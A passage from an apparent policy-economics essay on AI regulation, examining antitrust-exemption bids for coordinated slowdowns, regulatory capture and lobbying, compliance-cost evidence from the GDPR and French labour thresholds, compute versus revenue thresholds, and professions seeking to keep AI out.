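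When Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September 2026, he therefore asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but wrote that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption. Senators had already sought to add a narrow exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill earlier in the year (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

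Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a much wider request, for an exemption that would let the companies coordinate a slowdown. (In business, a "moat" is whatever protects a company from its competitors.) An exemption that let companies agree on launch dates would suspend much of the competition between them, whereas one that only let them compare security failures would leave it largely intact.

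Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies. He said companies that asked for both an antitrust exemption and new rules were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

Ferguson's suspicion has a sound economic basis. If the leading companies agree to slow down, outsiders can catch up and take their customers, so the agreement will last only if something holds the outsiders back. Regulation could do that, which makes the two requests worth more together than separately. But a sincere slowdown would also need to hold outsiders back, because it would do little for safety if a company outside the agreement built the dangerous model instead.

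Sacks made the simpler objection that companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down, which Bolt (2026) reported with approval in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", and the title of its piece, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, states his view of who is responsible. Anthropic has since shown that one company can delay on its own, though doing so may be expensive.

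Suppose two developers each sell $5 billion of AI services a quarter. If one launches its next model three months after the other, it loses half its sales for that quarter, or $2.5 billion, to its rival. If both launch three months late, each still sells $5 billion, so both might want a delay that neither would choose alone. Amodei made this case in September, when he wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Members of a cartel also restrict output together because none of them would profit from doing it alone. A coordinated delay for safety differs from a cartel in what the companies do with the time they gain, and in whether outsiders can check.

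Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September. According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they claim the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would reduce the value of a subscription. The plaintiffs say most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's essay within hours. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

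The subscribers who sued don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption. American courts generally protect such requests, even when competitors make them together and for selfish reasons. The case therefore depends on whether the companies made an agreement with each other, and praising a rival's essay in public is weaker evidence of that than a contract or a shared timetable would be. The subscribers complain that existing rivals would stop competing hard, whereas Sacks complains that new rivals could not enter the market.

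It's unclear whether the companies need an antitrust exemption at all. Miller, a practising lawyer, finds in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Lawfare published a proposal that the antitrust agencies issue guidance promising to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in April that he wanted a strong American industry but not unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) go further and call the request for an exemption "a ruse". If guidance would protect the safety work, a company that insists on a broad exemption is asking for more than safety requires.

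### Sincere, self-serving or both

The heads of leading AI companies may believe that AI is dangerous and want rules because a company that slows down alone would fall behind its rivals. Or they may exaggerate the danger to burden their rivals or to advertise how powerful their products are. They could also believe their own warnings and still prefer, among the rules that would reduce the danger, the ones that burden their own companies least.

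Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives the best evidence that the fear of AI is sincere. He points out that many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, some of them before the industry existed. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to get higher priority. This evidence makes it very unlikely that companies invented the danger as a lobbying tactic, though it doesn't show that any particular rule they propose is a good one.

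Restraint that costs a company money is better evidence of sincere concern than words are, because a company that only pretended to worry would avoid costs its rivals didn't share. Anthropic's six-week training delay and its transfer of staff from capability teams count in its favour. Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or large parts of its lead at many points. Mowshowitz accepts that this has sometimes happened, but adds that at other times Anthropic has failed to do the right thing or has had no real choice. Restraint has also helped Anthropic recruit, which offsets some of the cost. Amodei says that many recruits joined because of its reputation for responsible practices, and that other companies then copied those practices to compete for staff.

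OpenAI also paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident in July. Kahn reports that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. Because the pause followed a public failure, it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do unprompted.

A company that wanted to keep small rivals out would oppose exemptions for them. Amodei wrote in August that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down the leading developers and favour their smaller competitors. He says Anthropic objected when SB 1047 set a lower threshold than the $500 million in revenue that SB 53 later used. He would also limit the pace of only the very best models, so that others could catch up. By August Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year, 130 times the SB 53 threshold. SB 53 would be a poor way to shut out rivals, because the companies most able to challenge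 Anthropic, such as Google and Meta, can easily pay for what the law requires.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* calls restrictions on them the first pillar of Amodei's strategy, and compares him to a drug company designing an approval process that generic manufacturers can't afford. Amodei says he wants to leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks. Those risks are real, because users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. But if a law required every developer to be able to withdraw a model after release, Anthropic could comply by switching off access, as it did in June, while the developer of an open-weight model could not comply. Such a law would protect Anthropic from cheaper competition even if nobody had intended it to.

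Incumbents looking for protection often want a single federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields them from lawsuits. Amodei has opposed both, which fits better with sincere support for safety rules than with an attempt to keep rivals out. The bill that Anthropic took to members of Congress in October fits less well with sincere support. Merchant (2026), who calls the bill "a bad joke", reports in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* that it would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control.

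Critics accuse Anthropic both of seeking rules too heavy for anyone else and of seeking rules too weak to matter. The October bill would be of little use against competitors, since very few models would pose a danger on the scale it covers. But it would have given Anthropic a defence in June, when the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 over a demonstration that Anthropic considered minor. Mixed motives explain this best. Anthropic seems to believe in the danger, and it also drafts proposals with its own interests in mind. OpenAI's motives are less clear because its position has changed so often since 2023.

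### Lobbying for weaker rules

Most of the argument over regulatory capture in AI concerns strict rules that would block newcomers, but researchers who study the subject worry more about weak or missing rules. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts these as capture too, if industry influence brought them about. The 17 experts on American AI policy interviewed for the paper, who came from universities, government and civil society, mainly feared that companies would bring about no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others.

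The 17 people interviewed by Wei and colleagues described how this influence works. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer discussion towards some problems and away from others, or supply the measurements that regulators then adopt. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information that officials lack. These are opinions from a small sample that was not drawn from the companies, and they can't establish how often such influence changes a law. Wei and colleagues also cite firmer data showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and that industry organisations had hired 85 per cent of them.

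In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories. They then read 100 news articles and marked 249 places where an article described one of these mechanisms. The most common justifications in the articles were all arguments for fewer rules: that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires AI to advance.

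The count reflects what journalists chose to cover, so it would miss a deal that succeeded quietly. Birhane and colleagues also define capture very broadly. One of their largest categories includes breaches and disputed readings of copyright, privacy and labour law, many of which would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires that an industry steered the regulator or the law. Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, in the journal *AI & Society*, argues on philosophical grounds that AI safety rules are open to capture, but it does not measure how common capture is.

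The campaign against SB 1047 in 2024 is the clearest example of companies resisting a binding rule. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all opposed the bill. Opponents said it would hurt start-ups and open-source developers, although it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and versions of those models that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune. Anthropic asked legislators to make several changes, including dropping a proposed new agency and removing penalties that could apply before any harm had occurred. Legislators accepted several of its requests, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Amodei now says the company was "ambivalent".

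Newsom's veto came after this campaign and gave the companies the outcome they wanted, but that doesn't prove the campaign caused it. He said he vetoed the bill because it judged models by their size and cost and ignored how people would use them. Calling the veto regulatory capture also requires showing that the bill would have served the public, which its opponents deny.

Industry lobbying doesn't always succeed. Much of the technology industry supported the ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. The following month, a political fund called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It supports candidates who prefer light national rules to separate state laws, and the first candidate it said it would oppose was Alex Bores, the New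 York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that opposes Leading the Future.

The highest estimate of a developer's first-year cost of complying with an early version of that law was $562,000. Leading the Future's opening $100 million is about 178 times that amount. Its donors must therefore expect much more expensive rules to follow, or hope to influence much more than the paperwork that states require. Brockman later joined Altman in proposing that companies agree on limits to AI's abilities. He may have changed his mind about the danger, or he may simply prefer limits that the companies set together to laws that state legislators write.

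Accusations of capture are also part of this lobbying. Wei and colleagues question whether some of these accusations are sincere, because companies and investors make them when doing so serves their interests. An investor in companies that build on open-weight models gains if legislators see every safety rule as an attempt at capture by Anthropic. The accusation may still be true, but it deserves the same scepticism that Reason applied to Amodei.

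Amodei wrote in August 2026 that most of the industry had still been pushing to override state laws six months earlier. The mood changed once the federal government began vetting models. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that the industry, which had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach, was reeling, and that some in it longed for Biden-style regulation. Companies may therefore ask for a statute simply because they fear it less than an official's order with ninety minutes' notice.

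### Proposed safeguards against capture

Many people who distrust the companies still want AI rules. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but he would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Governments would find this difficult because they depend on the companies for much of what they know about frontier models.

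Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whom Sacks attacked, have developed a proposal for "regulatory markets", in which private regulators compete. The government would set a target, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and license private regulators to meet it. Every AI developer would have to buy supervision from one of them. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that missed the target. A developer could no longer protect itself by winning over a single agency, and a small company could choose a regulator that specialised in small companies.

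One objection to private regulators is that developers will choose the most lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade their mortgage investments and could go to another agency if they disliked the grade. The agencies rated many bad investments as very safe. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking regulators' results, but if the harm is a rare catastrophe, a lenient regulator could look successful for years. Wei and colleagues list influence over private regulators among 15 mechanisms of industry influence.

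Hassabis has suggested something closer to a single body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by American stockbrokers and supervises them under a federal regulator. Amodei supports the idea. Companies could not shop around for a lenient regulator if there were only one. But large members might dominate it, and it could then set standards that newcomers find hard to meet.

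The other main proposal, from Amodei, is to embed evaluators in AI companies, and Anthropic has begun working with some. He names METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as an example of a group that could do this. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps its promises and examine how it trains a model as well as the finished product. This makes false safety claims harder to sustain. It would also help settle the dispute over motives, since an evaluator inside the company could see whether it used a delay for safety work.

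As long as the arrangement is voluntary, however, a company can choose its evaluators and end their access, so the evaluators have a reason not to offend it. A law could remove that power. Few people can do the job, and many of them could earn far more at the companies they inspect. Wei and colleagues recommend funding that doesn't come from industry, better pay for regulators, stricter rules for officials who move between government and companies, and more technical expertise within governments. They offer no remedy for some problems, such as officials' tendency to trust people they see as part of their own group, and call for more research.

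Evaluators also check companies against a standard someone else wrote. If that standard favours incumbents, even honest evaluators will put other companies at a disadvantage by enforcing it. A legislature can reduce this risk by exempting small developers, as California did, and by setting an expiry date so that the rule's supporters must justify it again.

### Would fewer rivals mean slower progress?

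Even a rule that keeps rivals out might not slow AI much, depending on which rivals it excludes. Start-ups that are years behind the leaders don't determine how fast the best models improve. Excluding them would leave customers with less choice and higher prices, and might slow the spread of AI, but the leaders would train their next models on the same schedule.

Excluding a close competitor is different, because its next release forces the others to hurry. Suppose a leading company earns $20 billion a year from its current model and would earn $24 billion from a better one. If nobody else can build the better model, developing it adds $4 billion a year. But suppose a rival is about to launch such a model, and the leader's income would fall to $8 billion if the rival launched first. Launching before the rival is then worth $16 billion a year to the leader, four times as much. The economist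 Kenneth Arrow identified part of the reason in 1962: a monopolist's new product mostly replaces its own sales, so it gains less from innovating than a newcomer would.

Other forces work against a slowdown. Protected companies earn higher profits and can spend them on computing power. A company that uses its newest model to speed up its own research also has a reason to improve that model regardless of customers. And an American law can't shut down Chinese developers, who are not far behind. Chilson (2025) told a House subcommittee in *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape* that innovation and competition in AI were thriving. If so, a rule would have to remove several very rich companies before the remaining ones felt safe enough to slow down.

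A law designed mainly to exclude rivals therefore can't be relied on to slow frontier AI development, though it would probably raise prices. The antitrust exemption would act more directly, because it would let the fastest companies agree to slow down. It would exclude nobody, and the agreement would weaken as other developers caught up.

Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports the contrary view, that competition makes AI safer. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, since they can switch to a more reliable product. It is less plausible for dangers to people who are not customers, because a company that takes more care pays for it while its buyers see little benefit.

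Amodei's preferred design, which limits the best models and lets others catch up, would slow the frontier and increase competition, but it could do both only for a while. If the followers are six months behind and improve at the leaders' former pace while the leaders improve at half that pace, the followers catch up after a year. The limit would then have to cover them too, and whether it protected the incumbents would depend on how much more it cost a newcomer to comply than an incumbent.

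## Do compliance costs favour large firms?

Fixed compliance costs favour large firms, because a large firm can spread them over more sales. The most direct evidence from software comes from the EU's data protection law. After it took effect, fewer new apps appeared and websites briefly favoured the biggest suppliers. AI laws avoid much of this problem by exempting small developers, but exemptions can discourage those developers from growing and fail to cover dangerous small models.

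### How a fixed cost keeps firms out

Suppose a rule costs every AI developer $5 million a year in tests, documents and lawyers. That is 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 25 per cent for a start-up that takes in $20 million, a larger share than most companies keep as profit.

The rule also raises the size a firm must reach to survive. If a start-up keeps 40 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the computing its customers use, it needs $12.5 million in sales to cover the $5 million compliance cost. Investors who expect it to reach only $10 million won't fund it, even if they would have without the rule. The fixed cost is then a barrier to entry, and because it can keep new firms out without closing any existing ones, the businesses it prevents are hard to count.

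A cost that grows in proportion to sales gives large firms no such advantage. A levy of 1 per cent of revenue would cost the large company $500 million and the start-up $200,000. Waiting periods fall in between, because the financing cost of a delay is proportional to what a developer has spent on its model, but a start-up may have nothing else to sell while it waits.

A rule can favour large firms and still be worth having. Kahn accepts that restaurant chains probably find food-safety rules easier to meet than family restaurants do, but thinks the public is better off with the rules.

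### Profiting from a rule that raises your own costs

A large firm may want a rule that costs it money. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes a market with one dominant firm and many small rivals. If something raises the rivals' costs, they produce less and the price goes up. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own cost per unit does, even if it sells no more than before. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard that shuts rivals out and costs the dominant firm almost nothing.

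They compared this with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive competitors out and hopes to recover the money later. Raising rivals' costs is profitable immediately, works even if the rivals stay in business, and is often hard to reverse.

The size of the price rise depends on how buyers and rivals respond. If the dominant firm's output stays the same, the price rises by

*m* / (1 + *e*/(*rs*)),

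where *m* is the increase in the rivals' cost of making one more unit and *r* is their share of the market. The other two terms measure responses to a 1 per cent rise in price: *e* is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases, and *s* is the percentage by which rivals raise their output.

Suppose the rivals have 40 per cent of the market, *e* is 0.5 and *s* is 2. A rule that adds $10 to the rivals' cost raises the price by about $6.15, so the dominant firm profits if the rule adds less than that to its own cost. If buyers can easily switch to something else and *e* is 5, the price rises by about $1.38, and the dominant firm profits only if the rule adds less than that to its own cost.

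An AI safety audit is mostly a fixed cost, whereas the traditional theory dealt with variable costs, as Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs*. A fixed cost doesn't change what a rival spends to serve one more customer, so a rival that can pay it has no reason to raise its price. The large firm gains only if the cost drives a rival out or keeps one from entering.

That gain can still exceed the cost of compliance. If the $20 million start-up closes, all its customers move to the $50 billion company, and the company keeps half of the new sales as profit, it gains $10 million a year from a rule that costs it $5 million. But the same $5 million cost would not hurt a rival with revenue of $20 billion.

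Customers usually lose when costs rise, because prices rise too. Salop and Scheffman allowed for an exception when whatever raises costs also increases demand for the product. For example, a security test that persuaded cautious hospitals to buy AI tools might leave both the hospitals and the developers better off.

### Apps after the GDPR

The EU passed its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and began to enforce it on 25 May 2018. It restricts what firms may do with personal data and requires them to protect it. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of a firm's annual revenue, whichever is larger.

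*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter before GDPR took effect, and 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when it did. The number of available apps fell by about a third within a year, and the rate of new releases fell by 47 per cent.

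The apps that disappeared had only about 3 per cent of all usage, so users lost little when they went. Janßen and colleagues were more concerned about apps that were never launched. Apps launched after the law had 45 per cent less usage in total than earlier groups of new apps, almost the same as the fall in their number. The missing apps would therefore apparently have been about as popular as the ones that did appear. Janßen and colleagues reasoned that the law would have stopped only the failures if developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed. On the basis that they can't, the study estimates that the law would eventually reduce the value users get from apps by 32 per cent. If developers can predict success slightly, as some of the data suggest, the loss is 17.5 per cent.

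Some of this looks like the effect of a fixed cost. Average usage per new app rose, as we would expect if an app now needs more users to pay for itself. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already built. But the law also cut revenue. Of the developers who relied on advertising, 38 per cent reported earning less, which would have hurt them even if compliance had been free.

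The study has no control group, because the GDPR protects EU residents wherever the developer is based. In the year after the law took effect, 42 per cent of apps from EU developers disappeared. For developers in six distant countries, including Japan and India, the share ranged from 38 to 50 per cent. Janßen and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign of how far the law reached, but the rates would also be similar if Google had been removing apps everywhere.

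Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argue that the number of apps in Google's store fell because Google removed outdated apps, not because of the GDPR. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet a minimum technical standard, and in 2018 it carried out the store's first big clearance of outdated apps. The decline began in late March, almost two months before the GDPR took effect, when the store lost more than 116,000 apps in one day. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store shrank only from 2.03 million to 1.96 million apps between the second and third quarters of 2018.

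This objection casts serious doubt on the claim that the GDPR wiped out a third of existing apps. It weakens the finding about new apps less, because launches also fell by half in Apple's store, where Google's clearance had no effect. The app market may have been maturing, since both stores were about ten years old, but the evidence that the GDPR discouraged new apps is still reasonably good.

### Websites and their suppliers

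The app study doesn't show whether large firms gained. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) looked at this directly in *Privacy & market concentration*. They scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times in 2018, starting just before the enforcement date, and recorded which outside companies each site used for advertising, visitor statistics and other services.

A week after the deadline, the average site had cut its suppliers from 14.5 to 12.4, or about 15 per cent. About three-quarters of the fall came within days of the deadline, which makes another cause unlikely. Websites mostly kept the big suppliers. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9 per cent of the time.

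Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding the results, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. By this measure, concentration among the suppliers rose from 146 to 171, or 17 per cent. In advertising it rose by 25 per cent. Without Google and Facebook, concentration would have fallen slightly, so those two companies' gains explain almost all of the increase.

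By the end of 2018 overall concentration was back to its starting level, though advertising was still 6 per cent more concentrated than at the start. The recovery is hard to interpret. Websites had been adding suppliers for years and might have kept doing so without the law. European regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have concluded they could safely ignore the rules. A strictly enforced law might have had a more lasting effect.

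The small suppliers lost business because websites dropped them, whether or not they could afford to comply. A website that shares personal data with a careless supplier risks a fine itself, so it has a reason to prefer a well-known one. This could happen in AI too, and exempting small developers wouldn't prevent it. A bank that is liable for the mistakes of its AI software may buy from Google even if the start-up competing for the contract is exempt.

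Neither study shows that the GDPR did more harm than good. The 15 per cent fall in suppliers is partly what the law was meant to achieve, because each supplier dropped is one fewer company receiving visitors' data. After the law, the average app also asked for slightly fewer sensitive permissions, such as access to a phone's location. Using values from earlier research, Janßen and colleagues estimated that this was worth $1.13 to $11.25 a year to each user, compared with a loss of $28.74 from having fewer apps.

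The comparison is less one-sided than it looks. If the loss is 17.5 per cent instead of 32 per cent, the $28.74 figure falls to about $16. The researchers also had little confidence in the dollar value of the loss. Their estimate of the gain covers only app permissions and leaves out better security and the right to have data erased.

### The French rules that start at 50 employees

The usual way to protect small firms from fixed costs is to exempt them. A French firm with 50 or more employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. The exemption for smaller firms gives a firm with 49 employees a reason not to hire another.

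*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, uses tax and patent records for 182,347 French firms from 1994 to 2007 to test whether this affects innovation. The share of firms holding patents rose steadily with size until just below 50 employees, where it suddenly dropped. Above 50 it rose again, but more slowly. American and British data don't show this slower rise, and neither country has a similar jump in labour rules at 50 employees.

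Firms near the threshold might have differed in other ways, so the study also looked at how firms responded when foreign demand for their exports grew. Manufacturers generally patented more, but the increase was much smaller among those with 45 to 49 employees, as if they were avoiding growth that would take them past the threshold.

Aghion and colleagues then fitted an economic model to these patterns. They estimated that the rules act like a tax of about 2.6 per cent on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 per cent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent. These figures depend on the model, whereas the drop just below 50 employees is visible in the data. Most of the estimated loss comes from firms innovating less once they reach a certain size, because further growth brings them less profit.

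The loss was confined to minor improvements. A firm with a major invention expects to grow far beyond 50 employees, so the cost of passing that threshold hardly matters to it. Aghion and colleagues add that they calculated only the costs of the rules, and that the rules might still be worthwhile if people value job security highly enough.

### Where to draw the line for AI

AI laws set thresholds by computing power, revenue or both. California uses both (10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue), and the EU uses computing power (10^25 operations).

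California's revenue threshold probably does little to discourage start-ups from growing past it, although the host of a Lawfare discussion worried that such limits create a "perverse incentive" to stay below them, and the guest, Matt Perault, agreed. Even the $562,000 estimated for New York's similar law would be only about 1.1 per cent of the profit of a developer with revenue of $500 million and a 10 per cent margin, less than half the French figure. AI companies also grow too quickly to stay below a threshold for long. Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue in August 2026 was running at more than seven times its pace at the end of 2025.

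The incentive would be much stronger under the federal law Amodei has outlined, which includes embedded evaluators and the power to block training. A computing threshold is also easier to stay under than a revenue threshold. A developer could stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and improve the model in other ways. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that a system's abilities increasingly come from the software built around the model and the computing power used to run it, so it expects rules based on training compute to go out of date quickly.

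The same weakness could also let dangerous models escape regulation. LawAI, which advises on AI law, told California that better algorithms and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, may produce models that deserve regulation but fall below the computing threshold. It also warned that a law might keep regulating large models long after experience has shown them to be safe. LawAI recommends updating the thresholds regularly. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approval regulation of frontier models, also starts from a computing threshold. It lists among its five main challenges that the threshold may fail to separate safe models from dangerous ones.

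Andreessen Horowitz's *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* argues that regulation should depend on a company's revenue, because small and large companies are all trying to build powerful models and a test based on training can't tell them apart. This is a fair point about who can afford to comply. But the firm invests in start-ups that may have billions in funding and few sales. A revenue test would exempt these start-ups even if one spent $1 billion training a dangerous model, and low sales would not make that model any safer.

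Revenue is therefore a good measure of a firm's ability to pay but a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. Computing power is a better measure of danger, though a rough one. California uses revenue to judge ability to pay and computing power to judge danger, which limits the harm to small firms but still misses small models with dangerous abilities. Testing every model for those abilities would close that gap, but it would bring back a fixed cost for every firm.

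### Would small custom models be covered?

Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that Amodei's latest appeal to Congress had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Sacks objected that businesses making small custom models could not bear the fixed costs. He had made a related complaint in October about Anthropic's draft bill, which treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

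A rough calculation tests both claims. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the data. A business that adapts a 70-billion-parameter model using a billion tokens of its own data therefore needs about 4 × 10^20 operations. The costs below assume a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

| Model or threshold | Operations | Approximate computing cost |
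|---|---|---|
| Custom version of a 70-billion-parameter model | 4 × 10^20 | $600 |
| EU threshold and Anthropic's October draft | 10^25 | $14 million |
| California's threshold | 10^26 | $140 million |
| Leading frontier models, by Sacks's figure | 10^27 | $1.4 billion |

The custom model falls below the lowest threshold by a factor of more than 20,000. Sacks's claim about small custom models is therefore wrong for any law that counts only the computing a business adds. It could be right for a law that also counts the computing used to make the original model, as California's does. A California business that adapted an open-weight model already above the threshold might have to publish a transparency report, though it would avoid the larger duties unless its revenue was very high. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that a business that adapts someone else's model is not its developer.

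Sacks has a stronger case about start-ups that train their own models. By his figures, reported in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), the proposed threshold is about a hundredth of the computing used to train the leading models. A model trained at that level is hardly "at or near the frontier", which is how Amodei describes the law's target. A well-funded start-up can already afford a $14 million training run, and if computing prices halve every two years, the same run will cost about $3.5 million in four years. A fixed threshold would then cover many firms that are not considered frontier developers today.

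Raising the threshold as the leading developers advance would keep those firms exempt, but a model that can help someone build a weapon is still dangerous when stronger models exist. A revenue test like California's would spare most start-ups the expensive duties without changing the threshold.

### When training already costs a billion dollars

Even without regulation, very few companies can afford to compete at the frontier. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training a leading model at around $100 million in 2024 and described that as prohibitive for most firms. A $5 million compliance bill is unlikely to deter an investor who can finance a $1 billion training run.

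*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) explains why the market tends towards a few companies anyway. Training a leading model is very expensive, but serving each extra customer costs little, so the company with the most customers has the lowest average cost. Scarce chips, data and skilled staff add to the advantage. Vipra and Korinek expected this to move the market for the best models towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. Amodei agrees that the need for computing power concentrates economic power, though he expects more than one or a few companies to survive.

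Vipra and Korinek expected much stronger competition behind the frontier, where models are cheaper to build and many are open. Compliance costs could seriously harm that competition. A $5 million compliance bill would equal half the budget of a developer planning to train a $10 million model, and the app study suggests that discouraging such developers would prevent some future successes as well as failures. Exempting them would protect most of the competition behind the frontier and hardly affect the pace at the frontier.

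## Which professions and industries gain by keeping AI out?

Professions that charge by the task gain most from keeping AI out. A rule requiring a human to approve an AI's work can suit them better than a ban, because they can use the AI and still collect a fee. In the past, threatened groups have delayed new technologies, but rarely held off one that was far better than what it replaced. The safety reasons for today's rules are fairly strong for therapy and very weak for dock work.

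### Bans, licences and human approval

Suppose a tax adviser prepares 500 returns a year at $400 each, and could earn $250 doing something else in the time each one takes. Her rent is $150 a return, or $75,000 a year. Then software appears that does the same job for $20. She would lose most of her clients to it, but a ban on the software would preserve her $75,000.

A law requiring a licensed adviser to approve each return could earn her more than the ban would. If she charges $200 for approval and it takes $30 of her time, she makes $170 a return, or $85,000 a year. Her clients pay $220 in all, which is less than before, so they may not complain, even though they could pay $20 without the rule. Econlib's *AI vs the Rent Seekers* predicts that German tax consultants will lobby for such a rule and justify it by data privacy or liability.

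Employers often want to let AI in. A trucking company or a hospital that pays salaries saves money when AI does the work, so owners and workers in the same industry may lobby against each other. AI developers, who mostly lobby for weaker rules, are usually on the employers' side.

### Why losing income is not enough

Many groups have lost income to a new technology without managing to stop it. The British army, for example, put down the Luddites, textile workers who fought mechanisation between 1811 and 1813. In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) concluded that groups block a technology when it threatens their political power. A group strong enough to block a technology ought to be strong enough to let it in and tax the gains, which could leave the group richer. But if the group loses power, it can't count on collecting those taxes later.

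In their model, a monopolist also governs the country. It blocks a rival's better technology if

(*q* − *s*)*T* + *P* − *sR* > *C*,

where *q* is its chance of staying in power if it blocks and *s* its chance if it doesn't. *T* is the tax it collects from citizens while in power, *P* its profit from the old technology, *R* the tax it could collect from the rival, and *C* the cost of blocking.

Suppose *T* is 100, *P* is 10, *R* is 15 and *C* is 2. If the monopolist's power is safe either way, *q* and *s* are both 1 and the left side is −5, so the monopolist lets the rival in. If the new technology would cut the monopolist's chance of staying in power to 0.8, the left side is 18, so the monopolist blocks the rival.

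Acemoglu and Robinson used this to explain why Germany had 5,856 kilometres of railway in 1850 and the Russian empire only 501. Landowners in both countries stood to lose from industry. German landowners did not resist it because they expected to keep their political influence, while Russia's rulers feared that it would bring social and political change. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that this explanation is speculative.

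The theory fits lawyers and dockworkers only loosely because they don't govern a country, but they too can't be sure that a promise will be kept. Dockworkers who block the machines protect their bargaining power as well as their wages. If a government offered displaced dockworkers a pension, a later government could cut it once the union had no members left to strike.

### How markets outgrew the guilds

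Resistance can also fail because the technology's supporters get richer. In *Resistance to Technology Adoption*, Desmet and Parente (2013) use this to explain both the rise and the fall of guilds, the associations of craftsmen that controlled many trades in European towns.

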